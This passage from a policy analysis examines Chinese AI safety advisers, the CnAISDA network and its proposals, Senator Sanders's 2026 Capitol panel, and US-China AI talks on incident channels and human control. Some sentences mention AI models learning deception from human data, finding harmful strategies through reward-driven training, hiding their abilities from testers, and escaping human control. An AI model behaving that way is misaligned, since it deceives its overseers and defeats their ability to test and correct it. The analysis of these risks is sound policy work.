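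Beijing has so far leaned towards Fu's position, partly for reasons unrelated to safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China goodwill. It infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government may treat stronger models differently. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* (2026) describes signs that it may set different rules for different levels of risk. In late October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported new Chinese export controls on AI but judged them "not the end of open weight".

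### The Horizons essay

Fu returned to these themes in her essay for Horizons, the magazine of a Serbian think tank. Much of it reviews the book Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher. She admires the book but thinks it relies too much on Western history and offers too few concrete solutions.

Fu is harsher on American policy here than she was in Paris. She writes that the "sitting U.S. administration" discourages high-technology cooperation, keeps imposing restrictions meant to slow China down and has shown little willingness to discuss international AI governance. She warns against a Cold War mentality and says that both countries will suffer if cooperation fails. It is unclear which administration she means, because she calls a White House meeting of May 2023 recent but also cites a Chinese document from September 2025. She probably updated an older text, so she may have written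 the complaint about the Biden administration and published it under Trump.

She describes Chinese governance as a "relatively comprehensive regulatory system", with rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and the labelling of synthetic content, and says it aims to prevent systematic abuse in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields. This is generous, because the rules she names mostly concern what people see online, and the best support for her claim is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a standards committee document rather than a law. The Carnegie Endowment calls the framework a significant evolution in the risks it covers, but notes that the party's "unwavering focus" on information content continued alongside it.

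### A network in place of an institute

Someone on the Paris panel asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute. She answered that China now had an equivalent, a network set up with government support. She meant the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris on 11 February. Xue Lan chaired the launch, and his institute at Tsinghua helped organise it.

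Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the creation of the British and American institutes in November 2023, 15 months before the launch. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national counterpart. A month later, Communist Party leaders set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng had announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost exactly the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took.

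Its eight founding members are existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

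Fu said that a network lets everyone take part and share knowledge. Singer and colleagues suggest a more political reason, that a network saved the government from having to choose between rival institutions. Canada, France and India also spread the job across several organisations. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, was more sceptical, suggesting that Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government either had not settled on an approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

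As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, which suits its stated role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that CnAISDA describes this role as "representing China" in talks with foreign counterparts. Several members, including the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, test models, but they did so before the network existed.

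In Chinese, the body is called a network (*wangluo*), and "development" comes before "safety" in its name. In English, it is usually called an association, and "safety" comes first. Singer and colleagues think the order may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That is plausible, but the English name was less settled than their reading implies. In the BBC's report, Fu calls it the "AI Development and Safety Network", and the Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance used both orders in a single account of the launch. Some of the variation may be due to inconsistent translation.

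### The six launch proposals

CnAISDA presented a document in Paris with six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese:

1. Build a global governance framework with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for AI safety institutes.
2. Work together against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
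3. Seek scientific agreement on serious risks and red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research.
5. Create international research networks and expert panels to make AI more reliable and controllable.
6. Help developing countries govern AI, including through shared facilities for safety testing.

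The third proposal is the most striking, because it puts existential risk into a text from a body with government backing. The Chinese version is weaker, however, because it proposes only early warning about such systems and has no word for thresholds. The English phrase, "early warning thresholds", implies agreed levels of capability or danger that would trigger a warning. Neither version specifies who would issue the warning or what a developer would then have to do.

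The first proposal in CnAISDA's document is that the world should be able to curb the distribution (*fenfa*) and operation of dangerous models. This bears on Fu's argument with Bengio. The distribution of an open-source model would have to be curbed before release, so the proposal gives a reason to limit the openness that Fu had defended in the same city.

### What the network has done since

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told the session that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official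 had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people might use advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The session also produced an updated set of voluntary company commitments. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had endorsed the original version in December 2024, and five more then joined them. The new commitments include preventing risks in "frontier fields" and taking part in international dialogue, but the text does not define those risks. Concordia AI found that the published examples of company practice remained fairly generic. That October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described "obstacles to turning ambition into influence".

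China has since put its main diplomatic effort into a different body. On 16 July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its members are governments, while CnAISDA remains a network of Chinese research institutions.

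Two days later, CnAISDA held what appears to be its latest publicised event, a closed-door workshop on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. Fu's centre co-hosted it, and Xue gave a talk on assessing national AI capabilities. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from the United States and Britain and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards and what role bodies like CnAISDA should play.

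The organisers said that CnAISDA would continue research on evaluating frontier models, which suggests a broader role than the diplomatic one it had in 2025. But the tests and standards presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. The organisers gave no indication that CnAISDA has gained its own testers or the power to make Chinese companies submit models before release.

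## Proposals to the United States, the response and the official talks

### The panel at the Capitol

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, held a panel at the US Capitol on the existential risk of AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four agreed that prominent warnings were not overstated, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Agreeing did not commit Xue to Hinton's number, but it went further than what he told People's Daily readers in July.

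Zeng said that current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the technology understands. He had made the same argument in 2023, and his institute had since built a benchmark covering 94 classes of AI safety threat. He said they all trace back to human behaviour in the data that models learn from, and told the audience, "AI is a mirror." The comparison fits deception and prejudice, which a model can pick up from human writing, but it fits less well when developers train a model by trial and error and reward whatever works, since the model may then find a harmful strategy that no person ever showed it.

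Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that it was trying, "but so far, not enough and not very effective", according to a transcript published by his institute (Institute for AI International Governance, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*, 2026). He gave three reasons: people may not see the risks coming or understand how AI systems behave, the technology changes much faster than the rules, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together. These problems reinforce one another, because governments that disagree about the size of a danger have little reason to set aside a rivalry to address it.

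Xue's account of Chinese regulation was franker than his October article. He said that China writes rules quickly and accepts some holes in them, that regulators and companies should stop playing cat and mouse, and that the state should avoid heavy punishment except where there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". Writing rules fast and fixing them later makes sense for recommendation algorithms or chatbots, but it is poorly suited to loss of control, because by the time people can no longer stop a system, it is too late to fix the rule that allowed it.

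### Safe zones and public goods

Xue told Sanders that the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese today, he said, but a disruptive innovation could put firms from other countries ahead. He said the real race is among companies, to offer the best models at the least risk to society.

Xue's claim is hard to accept as a description, because he had just named geopolitics as a reason for failure and both governments treat AI as a contest. He is more convincing if he means that they should stop treating AI as a contest.

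He proposed that the two countries work together where their interests overlap, on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* reports that he called these areas "safe zones". The phrase is missing from his institute's transcript, which was probably edited, but appears in the institute's separate account of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). That account adds shared risk-monitoring systems and mutual recognition of standards. Under mutual recognition, a model that passed a safety test in one country would not have to pass an equivalent test in the other, so each government would have to trust the other's testers.

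The zones are based on the idea that AI safety is a global public good, which Xue had developed in a 2024 paper he led. That year Fu, Xue and Zeng all signed the Venice statement, which has the same idea in its title. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can be shut out. A published method for detecting that a model is hiding its abilities comes close to meeting this definition. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because each can wait for another to pay, which is the usual argument for paying for them together.

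Xue also made a stronger claim when he told Sanders, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." This is probably his best argument for an American audience. If the world is only as safe as its most careless country, Americans gain from better safeguards in Chinese laboratories even if they don't trust Beijing at all.

But much safety work is not a public good, because companies can keep their methods secret. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon contains some knowledge of how to build one, and a technique that makes a model follow orders more reliably is also useful to an army. Someone would have to decide which work belongs in the zones, and in the transcript Xue does not suggest who.

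### The attacks on the panel and Sanders's reply

The event drew criticism before it began. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had objected to Sanders including scientists from China. Fox News described Xue and Zeng as officials linked to the science ministry, because Xue chairs the national committee on AI governance, which the ministry backs, and Zeng has ties to it. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed to Tsinghua's links with the Communist Party. He complained that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus AI, while Sanders wanted to give the Chinese "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI.

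Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated. He said Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them.

The two men's government posts matter. A man who chairs a state committee is unlikely to tell an American senator that his government's AI policy is reckless, so his praise of Chinese regulation should carry less weight. But his post has no bearing on whether AI might escape human control, and Tegmark and Krueger, who hold no Chinese office, gave much the same warning. Calling the two men "officials" also overstates their role, since both advise the government and neither can commit it to anything.

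Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. That answers the complaint about talking to adversaries, but only partly answers Harrigan's objection to Chinese influence on American domestic rules, since a panel at the Capitol is meant to persuade Americans, whereas Trump meets Xi to bargain. Still, this panel had no power to write rules, and anyone could rebut the two men's arguments.

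Some sceptics of China accepted talks on certain conditions. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios that Washington must speak to Beijing about AI "from a position of strength". The administration came to hold a similar view. By September, Bessent was discussing AI with Chinese officials in talks he called "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

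### Are the talks really about chips?

Some in Washington suspect more broadly that Chinese talk about safety is a way to loosen American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China. If Chinese advisers can present AI as a danger that both countries must face together, the controls start to look like an obstacle to everyone's safety.

There is some basis for this. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help control risks") welcomed the talks in November but also accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-technology exports. Fu and Xue have both complained about American technology restrictions in articles about safety. On Sanders's panel, however, Xue did not mention chips or export controls in any of the answers his institute published.

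The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, strongly support scepticism about US-China cooperation on AI. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI sector. The two governments issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

One meeting isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, though. Each government arrived with its own grievance, and China's was about US chip controls, which do hold back Chinese companies. In November 2024 Biden and Xi also agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden did not relax chip controls in return.

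The best answer to the sceptics comes from former American officials, whose views Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this argument, Beijing's sincerity hardly matters, because American negotiators can learn what worries the other side and refuse to discuss chips.

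The United States has conceded little so far. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the safety talks were a scheme to loosen the chip controls, they had not succeeded by then.

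The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, the Chinese commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round of meetings covered tariffs and investment. This arrangement leaves open whether safety promises could be traded for commercial favours, which is easier when the same negotiators handle both.

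### From the Politburo to the White House

In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This was domestic policy, but it put emergency planning for AI on the leadership's agenda a year before Xue proposed joint protocols in Washington.

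Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. In July Xi gave the speech in Shanghai that Xue later credited with setting the direction for global governance, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China was now pursuing both a broad multilateral effort and narrower talks with the United States.

The main result of the narrow track came during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump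 was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The name does not mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss the superintelligence that worries Zeng. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Yangchengpai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) ("Foreign ministry spokesperson answers questions on AI"), said only that China respected the American wording. Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

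### The round due in November

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") gives the fullest Chinese description of what the next round might cover. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, quotes someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

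The article suggests that negotiators first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. A third item, giving China and other countries a fuller voice, is much vaguer. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought California could start building trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

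Bessent's public expectations overlapped with this. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

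Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue met. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention a dialogue round. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the round only as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately, or the round may have been postponed, perhaps because of the new chip rules, but no public evidence settles the question. If it was postponed, sceptics could cite it alongside the Geneva talks.

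The leaders' own meeting produced little beyond statements about human control. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account describes Xi speaking about AI in general and does not mention a military agreement. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

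Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the two to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

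### How much of this is their doing?

Several of the official steps resemble things that Fu, Xue and Zeng had asked for.

| What they asked for | Closest official step by early December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for emergencies (Xue) | Agreement on an incident channel | Public rules on what to report and how fast |
| Common standards and mutual recognition (Xue) | American hopes of exchanging testing practices | Any promise to accept the other side's results |
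| Joint work on safety technology (Xue) | None announced | A programme, money and a list of safe subjects |
| Joint help for developing countries (Xue) | A new international organisation, on China's initiative | A shared effort with the United States |
| Human control of AI (all three) | Xi's words in Shenzhen and Bessent's account of a military understanding | A way to check compliance |
| International audits of national rules (all three, in 2024) | None announced | Agreement by either government to submit to them |
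| Slower development, with safety first (Zeng) | None announced | Support from either leader |

The official talks most closely resemble the proposals on an emergency channel, which was the easiest request to grant. Rivals have often set up such channels, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, and governments that fear AI-enabled cyberattacks could have reached the idea without advice from Tsinghua. Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The 2024 dialogue statements already included that request, but neither government has put it into an agreement.

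The timing is another reason not to give the Capitol panel much credit. Trump and Xi were already expected to discuss AI safety at their coming summit before Xue and Zeng spoke, as Sanders noted during the event. The incident channel may have come more from Washington than from Beijing. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for such a line before the leaders met in September. Three days after the summit ended, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the mechanism followed the narrower American approach. Guo answered by restating China's support for the United Nations as the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("Chinese foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism").

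The case for influence is stronger over a longer period and inside China. Xi's words to Trump about human control are nearly the same as those in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee, though anyone worried about AI might use the same phrase. Ideas from the track two talks that Fu helped start may also have reached the negotiators. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed core participants in US-China track two dialogue for its article on the November agenda, but the article does not name them or say which ideas were theirs.

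This fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 assessment that advisers like these have access but hold a minority view, and CNA's 2026 report suggests that this was still largely true a year later. Officials who think AI is governable would give up little by accepting a hotline or a sentence about human control, but much more by accepting foreign audits or a slower pace of development.

Xue proposed mutual recognition of safety tests in Washington in April and again in his October article. Its adoption would be better evidence of his influence than the hotline, because two governments suspicious of each other would be unlikely to think of it on their own. Neither government had adopted it by early December.
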